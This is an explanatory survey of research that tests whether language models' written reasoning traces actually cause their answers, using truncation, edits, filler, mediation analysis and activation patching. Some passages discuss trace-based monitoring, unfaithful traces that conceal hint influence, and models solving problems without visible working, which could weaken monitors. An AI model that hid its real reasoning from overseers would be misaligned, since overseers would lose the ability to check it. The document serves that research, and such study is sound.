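# Testing whether written reasoning drives a language model's performance: interventions on trace length, wording and uncertainty

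## Reasoning traces and why correlation does not settle what they do

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Most current models write out some reasoning before they answer a difficult question. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, or a trace. Models tend to get more answers right when they write one, especially in mathematics and logic. The reasoning may well produce the answer, but higher scores alone do not establish this, because a model can write a sensible derivation and still reach its answer some other way. Researchers therefore alter the trace and measure the effect on the answer.

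### Tokens, traces and reasoning models

A model reads and writes text as tokens, short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, a rare word takes several, and punctuation marks often have their own tokens. The network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the network draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Each run is called a forward pass. Because the network has a fixed number of layers, a single pass can perform only a limited number of calculation steps in sequence, whether the next token is "the" or the answer to a competition problem.

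*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model can become much more accurate by writing more before it answers. Putting eight worked examples into the prompt (the text the model receives) more than doubled the largest models' accuracy on a set of school-level word problems. In one illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the model answers at once, it gives 27. When the examples in the prompt include reasoning, it writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9.

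Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, describe the process as two random draws. Write Q for the question, R for the trace, A for the answer and P for the probabilities that the model assigns:

$$R \sim P(R \mid Q), \qquad A \sim P(A \mid Q, R)$$

The model samples a trace given the question, token by token, and then samples an answer given both the question and the trace. Because both steps involve chance, the same question yields different traces on different attempts, and sometimes different answers. The model still has access to the question when it computes the answer, and nothing in the procedure requires the model to use the trace. As Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the trace does not cause the answer merely because it comes first.

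In 2022 users obtained traces with the right prompt, but developers now train models to write them. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, usually through reinforcement learning, to write a long trace before answering. The model attempts many problems, and training makes the traces that ended in correct answers more probable. The traces that Lanham and colleagues collected in 2023 averaged four sentences, whereas reasoning models often write tens of thousands of tokens, according to Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* Reinforcement learning of this kind rewards correct final answers but, as Liu and colleagues note, does not reward the model for relying on the trace, so a long trace could in principle contribute nothing to the answer.

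### Three explanations of the gain

The simplest explanation is that the model uses the content of the trace. Once "3" is written in the apple problem, the next forward pass can add 6 to it without redoing the subtraction. Writing results down breaks a long calculation into pieces that each fit within a single pass. If the model gets to 9 this way, changing the written 3 to a 5 should change the answer to 11. Wei and colleagues found an early sign that the order matters. When their examples placed the reasoning after the answer, accuracy fell to roughly its level without any reasoning. In a less welcome version of this explanation, the model uses information in the text that human readers do not see, perhaps encoded in word choice or punctuation. A paraphrase with the same meaning would then lower accuracy.

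The extra tokens may also help regardless of what they say. Each token between the question and the answer gives the network another position at which to compute and store intermediate results, which later positions can read. A row of dots might therefore provide some of the benefit of a derivation, but in theory not all of it. Dots add room for calculations side by side, while a written result passes from the network's last layer back to its first and so allows a longer sequence of steps. Tests on the models of 2022 and 2023 found no benefit from dots, but *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) rightly warned against extrapolating from that to larger models. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that two large open models do better on several tasks after a run of dots or numbers, and recovers intermediate results from the networks' internal states at those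 positions.

Finally, the model may have settled its answer before the trace begins. The trace could not then raise accuracy by itself, so the gain would have to come from something earlier. The training that taught a model to write long traces may also have made it better at mathematics, or an instruction to reason step by step may move the model towards the sort of careful prose in which answers are usually right. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) give this explanation some support in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. From the internal state of several small models just before the trace started, they could predict the final answer almost perfectly on questions about anachronisms and social norms, but much less well on logical deduction, where a trace tended to help most. Even a settled answer can change, though. The models hardly needed a trace on the anachronism questions,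 yet they changed their answers more than half the time when the experimenters supplied a misleading one.

More than one of these explanations can apply at once. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a set of fairly easy competition problems. It solved 45% of them with no trace, 51% with a count to 300 as filler, and 90.6% with real reasoning. The model therefore didn't need a trace for nearly half the problems, though it may still use one when it writes one. Extra tokens account for about 6 points of the gain, and the remaining 40 or so most plausibly come from the content. This split is rough because the reasoning could run to 12,000 tokens and the filler was far shorter, although longer filler did not help further. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, find that traces matter more to the answer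 as tasks get harder for the model. Within one trace, some lines may do the calculation while others restate it.

Anyone who monitors a model by reading its traces needs to know which explanation applies. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend checking traces for signs that a model intends to misbehave, and warn that the opportunity to do so may be fragile. A harmless-looking trace gives little reassurance if the answer never depended on it. Even if the answer did depend on it, the trace may misdescribe how the model reached that answer. Models are also becoming able to solve harder problems without a trace. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, problems that take a strong contest student about 40 minutes, whereas the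 limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) treats this ability as an imperfect indicator of how hard a model is to monitor.

### How difficulty misleads

Plotting accuracy against trace length over a large log of attempts would not show what traces do, because the difficulty of the problems affects both. A model writes longer traces on hard problems and also gets more of them wrong. A factor that affects both the trace and the answer in this way is a confounder, and it can make the two correlate even if neither affects the other.

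Some invented numbers show how badly this can go. Suppose that a model usually spends 500 tokens on an easy problem and solves 90% of them, and that it spends 3,000 tokens on a hard problem and solves 30%. Suppose also that doubling the length of the trace really does help, by five percentage points, for both kinds of problem. The log holds 100 attempts of each sort:

| Problem | Trace length | Solved |
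|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 tokens | 90 of 100 |
| Easy | 1,000 tokens | 95 of 100 |
| Hard | 3,000 tokens | 30 of 100 |
| Hard | 6,000 tokens | 35 of 100 |

If nobody recorded difficulty, the analyst has only trace lengths and outcomes. The model succeeded in 185 of 200 attempts (92.5%) with traces of 1,000 tokens or fewer, and in 65 of 200 (32.5%) with longer ones. On a straight line fitted to the four rows, the success rate falls by almost 20 percentage points for each doubling of length, although doubling a trace actually raises it by 5. A developer who relied on that line and halved every trace would expect a large improvement but make performance worse.

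Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper, although Pearson and Yule had described similar effects about half a century earlier (*Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors*, 2025). A milder form, in which the trend vanishes within groups instead of reversing, appears in research on traces. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compares how much answers depend on the trace in different languages. Reliance is higher in languages where the model is less confident, with a correlation of −0.97 between confidence and reliance, but within a single language the correlation is practically zero. Someone who looked only at the language averages might wrongly infer that individual answers depend more on the trace when the model is less confident.

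Confounding can also make long traces look more useful than they are. If a model gave up quickly on problems far beyond its ability and worked at length on those it could solve, its long traces would end in correct answers more often, even if most of their text were padding. Comparisons between models have the same weakness, because a newer model may write longer traces and be more capable for unrelated reasons.

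One remedy is to compare attempts at the same question. Feng and colleagues collect 16 traces per question and measure each against the average for that question, which removes the effects of difficulty and any other property of the question. On this comparison, shorter traces are generally more accurate. But two attempts at one question can still differ in ways that affect both length and accuracy. An attempt that starts with a bad idea tends to run long, because the model has to back out of it, and it also fails more often. The false start may cause the failure, rather than the length. Analysts can adjust for false starts and other such factors, but they cannot know whether they have found them all.

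### What an intervention adds

In an intervention, the experimenter changes the trace, or how the model produces it, while holding the question and the model fixed. The experimenter chooses which attempts get the longer trace, so trace length no longer depends on the problem's difficulty or on a bad start. In the invented example, the experimenter runs 100 easy and 100 hard problems, each once at the usual length and once at double that length. Successes rise from 90 to 95 on the easy problems and from 30 to 35 on the hard ones, so accuracy over all 200 rises from 60% to 65%. This pooled figure gives the correct effect of doubling the length even if nobody knows which problems are hard.

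That is the ideal. In practice the way an experimenter makes a change can have effects of its own. A model that has to keep writing after it has finished may simply repeat itself, and a clumsy edit may throw it off because it would never have written such a sentence. The main manipulations are these:

- Cutting the trace partway and making the model answer at once tests whether the rest of the reasoning was necessary.
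- In an edit, the experimenter alters one step, for instance by changing a 3 to a 5, and usually lets the model continue from there.
- To lengthen a trace, experimenters often append the word "wait" where the model was about to stop; to shorten one, they can limit the number of tokens.
- A paraphrase changes the wording and keeps the meaning, which would disrupt a private code.
- A summary keeps the main results and drops most of the path that led to them.
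- Filler, such as dots or an unrelated text of the same length, preserves the extra tokens and takes away the reasoning.
- Experimenters can also change the confidence that a trace expresses, for example by inserting a firm assertion of a wrong answer, as Jia and Mu do.

No single manipulation shows which explanation is right. If the answer stays the same when the trace is cut at the halfway point, the model may not have needed the trace at all, or it may have needed only the first half. If accuracy drops sharply when dots replace the trace, the content probably mattered, but the dots may also have lowered accuracy because they were so unlike the model's normal text. Lanham and colleagues tried cuts, edits, paraphrases and filler on the same model, and intended each test only to rule out one way in which a trace can mislead.

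## What it means for a trace to cause an answer

A question can influence a model's answer by two routes: through the trace, or directly, since the model can still read the question when it answers. A causal graph draws each possible influence as an arrow between the question Q, the trace R and the answer A:

$$Q \longrightarrow R \longrightarrow A \qquad \text{and} \qquad Q \longrightarrow A$$

A model may use only one of these routes on a given task. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs with Chain-of-Thought Are Non-Causal Reasoners*, tested for each arrow in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. On GSM8K, a standard set of school-level word problems, accuracy fell by 72 percentage points when they put random digits into the trace, but hardly changed when they suggested a wrong answer in the instructions. On addition of six- and nine-digit numbers, neither a scrambled trace nor a perfect one changed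 accuracy significantly, but the wrong suggestion lowered it by 55 points. The model's answers to word problems evidently depended on the trace, while its sums came more or less directly from the prompt. Tests like these can detect an arrow, while mediation analysis, a statistical method, estimates how much influence passes along each route.

### Direct and mediated effects

The simplest comparison is between answering with a trace and answering without one. Write p(x, r) for the probability that the model gives a particular answer after question x and trace r, R(x) for a trace that the model writes in response to x, and ∅ for an empty trace. The total effect of allowing a trace is

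$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,p(x, R(x))\,] - p(x, \varnothing)$$

where E is the average over the traces that the model might write. For Claude Opus 4.5 on Greenblatt's competition problems, this effect was about 46 percentage points, extra tokens included.

To follow a question's influence along each route, the experimenter needs two versions of the question, x₀ and x₁, and the traces that the model writes for them. The change from x₀ to x₁ then has three effects:

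$$\text{Total effect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(x_1, R(x_1)) - p(x_0, R(x_0))\,]$$

$$\text{Natural direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(x_1, R(x_0)) - p(x_0, R(x_0))\,]$$

$$\text{Natural indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(x_0, R(x_1)) - p(x_0, R(x_0))\,]$$

To measure the direct effect, the experimenter changes the question and keeps the old trace. To measure the indirect, or mediated, effect, the experimenter keeps the old question and swaps in the new trace. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) credits the idea of the direct effect to Robins and Greenland, and the formal definition to Judea Pearl.

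Suppose x₀ is a multiple-choice question and x₁ is the same question with an added remark that a professor favours answer B. The invented figures below are the probabilities that the model answers B.

| | With the trace written for x₀ | With the trace written for x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Question x₀ | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Question x₁ | 0.35 | 0.80 |

The total effect of the remark is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. The direct effect is 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15, and the mediated effect is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. These two add up to only 0.55.

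The missing 0.05 arises because the remark and the new trace reinforce each other, which statisticians call an interaction. Swapping the trace raises the probability of B by 0.40 when the remark is absent, but by 0.45 when it is present. Perhaps the new trace leaves B slightly ahead of C, and the professor's opinion then leads the model to choose B. Both effects are measured from x₀ with its own trace, so neither includes the extra 0.05.

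An analyst can make the direct and mediated effects add up to the total by measuring one of them from the changed condition instead of the original one. The direct effect of 0.15 plus a mediated effect of 0.45 gives 0.60, and so does the mediated effect of 0.40 plus a direct effect of 0.20 measured with the new trace. The trace's share of the total is 75% with the first pair and 67% with the second, so researchers need to state which pair they used. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* defines the mediated effect as the total minus the direct effect, which guarantees the sum. An earlier version of the paper reported that the parts matched the total to within about 10⁻¹⁶, but the current version drops that figure because it tested only the computer's subtraction.

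### Premises behind the numbers

Two of the four probabilities in the table come from mismatched pairs, in which the model gets one question and the trace for another. An experimenter can create such a pair by pasting the trace under the other question and running the model. Researchers who study people can't observe the equivalent combination. Peña (2026), in *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects*, gives the example of an employer who changes the staff's working arrangement. The direct effect on productivity is the effect of the change when some intermediate factor stays as it would have been under the old arrangement, but no employee works under both arrangements at once.

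That removes a practical obstacle, but the results measure the two routes only under certain premises:

- The experimenter decides which version of the question the model receives. This holds by design.
- Nothing unrecorded affects both the trace and the answer. This is often doubtful for people. A language model computes its answer from the text, so the question and the trace together leave no room for a hidden factor, unless the experimenter selects traces by how they turned out.
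- The traces for x₀ and x₁ differ only because the questions differ. Since each trace involves chance, the experimenter has to average over many, and they should come from the model under test.
- The model uses a borrowed trace in the same way as it would use its own.

The last premise is the most likely to fail. If the borrowed trace discusses a different subject from the question, the model may follow it anyway, ignore it, or point out the mismatch and start again. The probabilities of 0.60 and 0.35 in the example would then describe how the model handles a mismatch it would never produce itself, and so would the direct and mediated effects calculated from them. The total effect avoids this problem because it uses only matched pairs. *LIFT* (2025) raises the same concern about single edited steps.

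### Early results with swapped traces

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, carried out an early mediation study of traces. They had GPT-4 rewrite each question so that the reasoning would change, and filtered the results by hand. "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" became a question about Neptune, for example. The original trace says that the two gods represent different elements, while the new one says that both are gods of the sea. The researchers then swapped either the question or the trace and recorded the fall in accuracy, in percentage points:

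| Task | Model | Mediated effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no general knowledge) | ChatGPT | 15.3 | 9.1 |
| | GPT-4 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | ChatGPT | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| | GPT-4 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | ChatGPT | 21.1 | 27.4 |
| | GPT-4 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

On word problems, GPT-4 has a much lower mediated effect than ChatGPT, partly because it detects when a trace belongs to another problem. Paul and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often treated the borrowed steps as mistakes and went on to write correct ones. Its answers may still have depended entirely on written reasoning, but on the steps it wrote itself rather than those the experimenters supplied.

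The source of the trace matters too. In a second experiment, twelve models received traces written by GPT-4. ChatGPT's mediated effect on word problems was almost the same as before, at 57.8 points, but on StrategyQA it dropped from 15.3 to 2.6. The paper calls these effects "controlled", but that term usually refers to a controlled direct effect, in which the intermediate variable has the same fixed value for everyone (*Bayesian Mediation Analysis for Individualized Treatment Rules*, 2026).

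Accuracy is also a limited measure, because swapping the trace can lower it only on problems the model would otherwise have answered correctly. The mediated effect for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, fell from 67 points on two-step word problems to 38 on six-step ones. Paul and colleagues take this as a sign that longer reasoning is less faithful, but it could equally mean that the model answered fewer of the longer problems correctly to begin with.

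### Hints that leave the question intact

Adding a hint creates a much smaller mismatch than changing the subject. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, with and without a hint towards an answer the model had not originally chosen. They studied traces that did not mention the hint. These traces fit the unhinted question quite well because they discuss the same facts and options. They measured the change in the probability of the hinted answer rather than counting correct answers, so they could also detect small shifts.

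The main test used three models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. When the hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, the mediated effect was distinguishable from zero for every model and task, so some of the hint's influence passed through the trace even though the trace never mentioned the hint. The mediated effect was larger than the direct effect on two of the three question sets for Llama 3 8B, while the direct effect was clearly larger on two for Google's Gemma 3 4B.

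The balance between direct and mediated effects depended on the form of the hint. When the answer appeared openly in a block of metadata, the direct effect generally dominated. When the hint consisted of black squares beside the favoured options, more of the influence passed through the trace. For Qwen 3 32B, a larger reasoning model, the mediated effect of the metadata hint was negative. The trace it wrote after seeing the hint made the hinted answer less likely once the hint was removed. Direct and mediated effects can therefore have opposite signs, so a small total effect may result from two large effects that mostly cancel.

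The weak point is the label "did not mention the hint", which another language model assigned as judge. When checked against human labels, this judge caught only 31% of the traces that did mention the hint. Some traces given this label may therefore have mentioned the hint explicitly, and if a trace includes a professor's preference for B, that preference could easily affect the answer through the trace.

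### Looking inside the network

Experimenters can also leave the text alone and alter the network's hidden states, the lists of numbers that it computes at each token and layer. In activation patching, they run the model on two texts and copy hidden states from one run into the other. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, patched the states at the trace's tokens with states from a run that had no trace, and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell. As a control, they patched the same number of randomly chosen tokens outside the trace. Apart from some safeguards against very small values, their index for each layer is

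$$\text{index} = \frac{\max(0,\; D_{\text{trace}} - D_{\text{control}})}{D_{\text{trace}} + D_{\text{control}}}$$

where each D is a fall in log-probability. If patching the trace costs 0.6 and patching the control tokens costs 0.2, the index is 0.5. If the trace tokens matter no more than other tokens, it is zero.

Averaged over layers and 20 StrategyQA questions, the index ranged from 0.123 for a small Microsoft model to 0.000 for Qwen3-4B. The experiments give little support for Sathyanarayanan and colleagues' conclusion that models often write plausible reasoning without using it. The StrategyQA "traces" were facts and evidence from the dataset, not text that the models had written. On another set of questions, where the index was close to zero nearly throughout, the prompt contained "Let's think step by step" but no reasoning. The results on word problems came from DialoGPT, an old model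 built for conversation. Even with proper traces, a low index at one layer does not necessarily mean that the model bypassed the trace, as the paper acknowledges, because later tokens may already have picked up the information at an earlier layer.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) found very different behavior in the same Qwen3-4B in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* They gave it chains of invented facts to look up, two to six links long, and had it write down the result of each link. They then patched the hidden states at one written result with states from a run in which that result was different. They knew which answer the altered chain should lead to, so they could check for that answer rather than for any change. The model gave the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they patched random positions. The effect had disappeared by layer 20 of 36,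 which fits the idea that later tokens use information from a written result early in the network.

Changing the written word produced the predicted answer more often, in 88.2% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane infer that text editing exaggerates how much the steps matter. But patching the original fact in the prompt succeeded only 83% of the time, even though that fact should determine the answer, so some of the gap probably comes from the limits of patching. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps less as the chains grew, from 68% at two links to 30% at six. Both models did artificial look-up tasks with instructions to write out every step.

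### Needing a trace and using it

A model may be able to answer without its trace and still use the trace when there is one. Take the earlier problem about 23 apples, and suppose that a model answers 9 whether or not it writes anything first. Allowing a trace then has no effect on the answer. But if the experimenter changes the written 3 to a 5 and the model answers 11, the trace affects the answer even though the model did not need it. Jia and Mu draw this distinction between early answering, which cuts the trace to test whether the model needs it, and their own method, which plants an error to test whether the trace constrains what comes next. GPT-4's behaviour on swapped word problems suggests the reverse case, in which a model may well need to write reasoning but does not follow the wrong reasoning.

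Pearl defines necessity and sufficiency exactly, and *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies his definitions to traces. Let y be the correct answer, r a complete trace, and r′ the same trace with one step replaced and the later steps written anew. Writing do(r) means that the experimenter sets the trace to r.

$$\text{Probability of sufficiency} = P(A_{do(r)} = y \mid A \neq y)$$

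$$\text{Probability of necessity} = P(A_{do(r')} \neq y \mid A = y)$$

Sufficiency is the probability that an attempt that failed with another trace would have succeeded with r. Necessity is the probability that a successful attempt would have failed without the step. If r always leads to the right answer, the probability that a step is both necessary and sufficient equals the failure rate after replacing that step.

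A trace can be sufficient for an answer even when no single step in it is necessary. To find 99² + 99 + 1, a model might write 9,801 + 99 + 1 = 9,901 and then confirm it with 99 × 100 + 1 = 9,901. Either calculation is enough, so removing one does no harm, but removing both might. An important step can therefore seem to have no effect when it is removed alone.

Yu and colleagues used their scores to prune traces. On GSM8K, one version of the method cut the average trace from 8.1 steps to 2.0 and raised accuracy from 90% to 97%. Because the method uses the correct answer, this gain does not show what the model could do unaided. In a fairer test, they put the pruned traces in the prompt as worked examples. With these, DeepSeek-V3 solved 99.9% of the problems, compared with 97.6% with ordinary examples, and wrote a third as much. Much of the text it usually wrote on easy problems was evidently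 unnecessary.

"Sufficient" can also mean that a trace contains enough information for someone else to work out the answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, use the word in this sense, and combine it with necessity and a further property, completeness. A trace is complete if the question reveals nothing more about the answer once the trace is known:

$$I(Q; A \mid R) \approx 0$$

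where I is the information that Q still provides about A given R. None of these properties implies the others. A textbook derivation can be sufficient for a reader while the model ignores it, and a model can depend on a trace that leaves out something important from the question.

In one experiment, Jia and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was correct three times out of four. They altered the guess in the prompt or in the trace and compared how far each change moved the answer. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the prompt gained influence relative to the trace as training went on. When only the trace's tokens contributed directly to the updates, the trace's influence stayed at least roughly equal to the prompt's. Developers can therefore shift the balance between prompt and trace, perhaps without meaning to. Measuring that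 balance is harder. One of the paper's necessity scores, computed from log-probabilities, ranked two test models in the wrong order.

### Load-bearing and faithful

A trace can determine the answer and still misrepresent where the answer came from. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm. The prompt contains a false hint, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The model works through Pythagoras' theorem, copies 32 into its last step and answers 32 without mentioning the hint. The answer may well depend on that last step, since correcting 32 to 30 there could change it. Yet someone reading the trace would attribute the error to bad arithmetic.

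Barez and colleagues set out four requirements for a faithful trace. Its steps must matter, so that replacing a step with its negation would affect the answer. The answer must depend on the stated reasons, not on undisclosed ones. The trace must disclose every critical cause, but it need not include every internal calculation. Finally, the reasoning should be sound, though they concede that a faithful account of faulty reasoning would itself be faulty. Mediation studies provide evidence mainly about the first two requirements.

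Zaman and Srivastava object to treating an unmentioned hint as proof of unfaithfulness. Any verbal account must compress what happens in a network, so it may be incomplete without being false. When they sampled 16 hint-following traces per question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor hint approached 90% for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. Extra samples made little difference for the metadata and black-square hints, which is hard to explain by compression alone. Much of the dispute depends on what the reader wants from the trace. A summary may reasonably omit a minor influence, but a reader checking for improper influences needs to know about any that changed the answer.

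*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) uses a method called transplant resampling to study silent influence directly, starting with traces in which a model adopted a misleading cue's answer without mentioning the cue. The experimenters cut each trace at every fourth sentence, place the opening part under the same question without the cue, and sample 30 answers from each cut. Any shift towards the misleading answer must come through the text of the trace, and comparing the cuts shows where the shift builds up. The study kept only cases in which the cue had worked, so these results describe successful misdirection rather than the average effect of a cue.

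An influence can persist even when the trace reveals it. Jia and colleagues also trained a model on mathematics without hints and then tested it with wrong ones. With their modified training, the model was about as likely to follow a wrong hint as with ordinary training, but its traces kept mentioning the hint, while the ordinary model's traces mentioned it less and less. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that a useful trace also doesn't have to be a correct derivation. When Bao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on addition, it reached the right sum after incorrect working in 74% of six-digit problems.

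### Writing a trace and reading it back

A model's next-token probabilities are the same whether it wrote the preceding text itself or an experimenter pasted identical text in the same place. But changing a step can have a different effect while the model is writing than it does in a finished trace. If an experimenter changes a number during writing, every later line can change as a result. In a finished trace, the later lines are already written and may include a final line that states the answer, which the model can copy regardless of what the changed number implies.

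Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, measured both effects in a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, on GSM8K. To study writing, he stopped the model after each step and asked for its answer. Accuracy rose as the model wrote, from 1.5% with the question alone to 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% with the complete trace. To study reading, he gave the model finished traces in which every step was correct but the last line stated a wrong answer. The model adopted the wrong answer 63% of the time, and 69% of the time when it had written the steps itself, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A much larger model, Qwen 2.5-32B, adopted the wrong answer only 1% of the time.

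The small model needed its intermediate steps to reach an answer, but someone who saw only its finished-trace results might conclude that the steps played no part. The mediated effect can also be misread. If the swapped trace ends by naming option B, a large effect may mean that the model followed the argument for B, or only that it copied the letter.

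## Cutting the trace short

A model that needs its whole trace should often answer differently when it has only part of it. Early answering tests for this by cutting the trace partway and adding a short request for the answer. The rest of the text is the original question and the model's own reasoning about it. This avoids the mismatches that can occur when traces are swapped, though the results are still harder to interpret than to collect.

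### How early answering works

The method takes four steps:

1. The model answers a question in the ordinary way, and the experimenter keeps the trace and the final answer.
2. The experimenter divides the trace into sentences, paragraphs or blocks of tokens.
3. At each division, the experimenter gives the model the question and the trace up to that point, then asks for the final answer. With a reasoning model, this usually means inserting the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer line.
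4. The experimenter checks whether each forced answer matches the one the model gave after the complete trace.

The method compares the model's answer after each cut with its own final answer, whether or not that final answer is correct. If a model answers B from the start and B is wrong, every cut counts as a match. The method therefore finds where the answer stops changing, which may not be where it becomes correct.

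To reduce the results to one number, the experimenter plots the share of matches against the fraction of the trace provided, and measures the area between the curve and the top of the plot. This is the area over the curve, or AOC:

$$\text{AOC} = 1 - \int_0^1 m(f)\,df$$

where m(f) is the share of forced answers that match after a fraction f of the trace. Suppose that five equally spaced cuts give these results:

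| Fraction of the trace provided | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches with the final answer | 40% | 50% | 60% | 90% | 100% |

With straight lines between the points, the average heights of the four strips are 0.45, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95. Each strip is a quarter of the plot wide, so the area under the curve is 0.675 and the area above it is 0.325.

A score of zero means that no part of the trace changed the answer. Scores near 1 are rare on multiple-choice questions because some early guesses match the final answer by chance. A model that guessed at random among five options at every cut except the last would score 0.70.

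The average curve can also mislead about single traces. If every answer settles abruptly, but each at a different point, the average still rises smoothly. A cut at the halfway point cannot serve as a stopping rule, because the length of a trace is unknown until the model finishes it. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) therefore treats cuts at fixed fractions as a way to analyze traces after they are finished.

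### The study by Lanham and colleagues

Lanham and colleagues introduced the score in 2023. They tested a chat model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, sampled 100 traces for each question, and cut each trace short after every sentence in turn. They also tried three other manipulations. For one of these, adding mistakes to the trace, they calculated a score in the same way.

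| Task | AOC, cutting | AOC, added mistakes | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% | 1.0 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% | 4.4 |
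| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% | 2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% | 2.3 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% | 0.8 |

The trace changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on the three science sets and more than 60% of the time on AQuA, where the answer often didn't settle until the last two sentences.

The cutting score measures how much the trace influences the answer, whether or not it improves accuracy. The score and the accuracy gain from the trace are both high on AQuA, but among the other seven tasks their correlation is about −0.1. On LogiQA, for example, the trace changed many answers, but right answers became wrong almost as often as wrong ones became right. On HellaSwag, the changes lowered accuracy overall.

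In the test with added mistakes, another language model rewrote one sentence of the trace to include an error, and the tested model continued from there. In one AQuA problem, 30% of a people called Huhulians own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The original trace multiplies the two percentages and gets 7.2%. After the experimenters changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The tasks ranked in nearly the same order as with cutting, but every score was higher. Unlike a cut, which only withholds information, an added error can push the model towards a wrong answer. Chance probably also contributed, because the model wrote the rest of the trace again and might have reached a different answer even without the mistake.

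The other two tests checked whether the trace helps for reasons other than its visible reasoning. Replacing the trace with dots, up to the length of the longest trace for that question, did not raise accuracy on any task and slightly lowered it on some. In the paraphrase test, a language model that could not see the question reworded the opening of the trace, and the tested model continued from there. Accuracy hardly changed, so the gain probably did not depend on information hidden in the exact wording. Lanham and colleagues reworded only the opening because the last sentences nearly always state the answer, and a paraphrase of them would have revealed it.

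Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, this time only by removing the whole trace. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, answers with and without a trace matched more often for larger models and for easier sums. They concluded that a model produces faithful reasoning only when it is capable enough to use a trace for the task but not so capable that it doesn't need one.

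### Ability and the score

That conclusion confuses how well the model can answer without a trace with how closely it follows one. A model that is usually right both with and without a trace must usually give the same answer both times. On ARC Easy, where accuracy was 96% either way, the two answers could differ on at most 8% of attempts, however closely the model followed its reasoning when it had a trace. The low score for ARC Easy mainly reflects how easy the questions were for the model.

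Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size comparison on three families of open models and found the same pattern in some of them, though it began at different sizes. They also found that small models tend to favour a particular letter, which by itself makes their answers more likely to match with and without a trace. To adjust for this, they divided the share of matching answers by how often a model chose the same letter after the options were shuffled. In a linear fit, accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the adjusted score (R² = 0.74). The adjustment itself produces some of that relationship, since an accurate model switches letters whenever the right option moves, but Bentham and colleagues still had good reason to doubt that the score measures faithfulness.

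Human judgements give further reason for doubt. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared several scores based on models' outputs with human labels of traces as faithful or unfaithful. The measure was AUROC, here the probability that a score ranks a random unfaithful trace above a random faithful one, with 0.5 being chance. Flagging every wrong answer as unfaithful gave an AUROC of 0.696, at least as good as any of the purpose-built scores. Those scores reached 0.63 to 0.67 among correct answers, but none did detectably better than chance among wrong answers.

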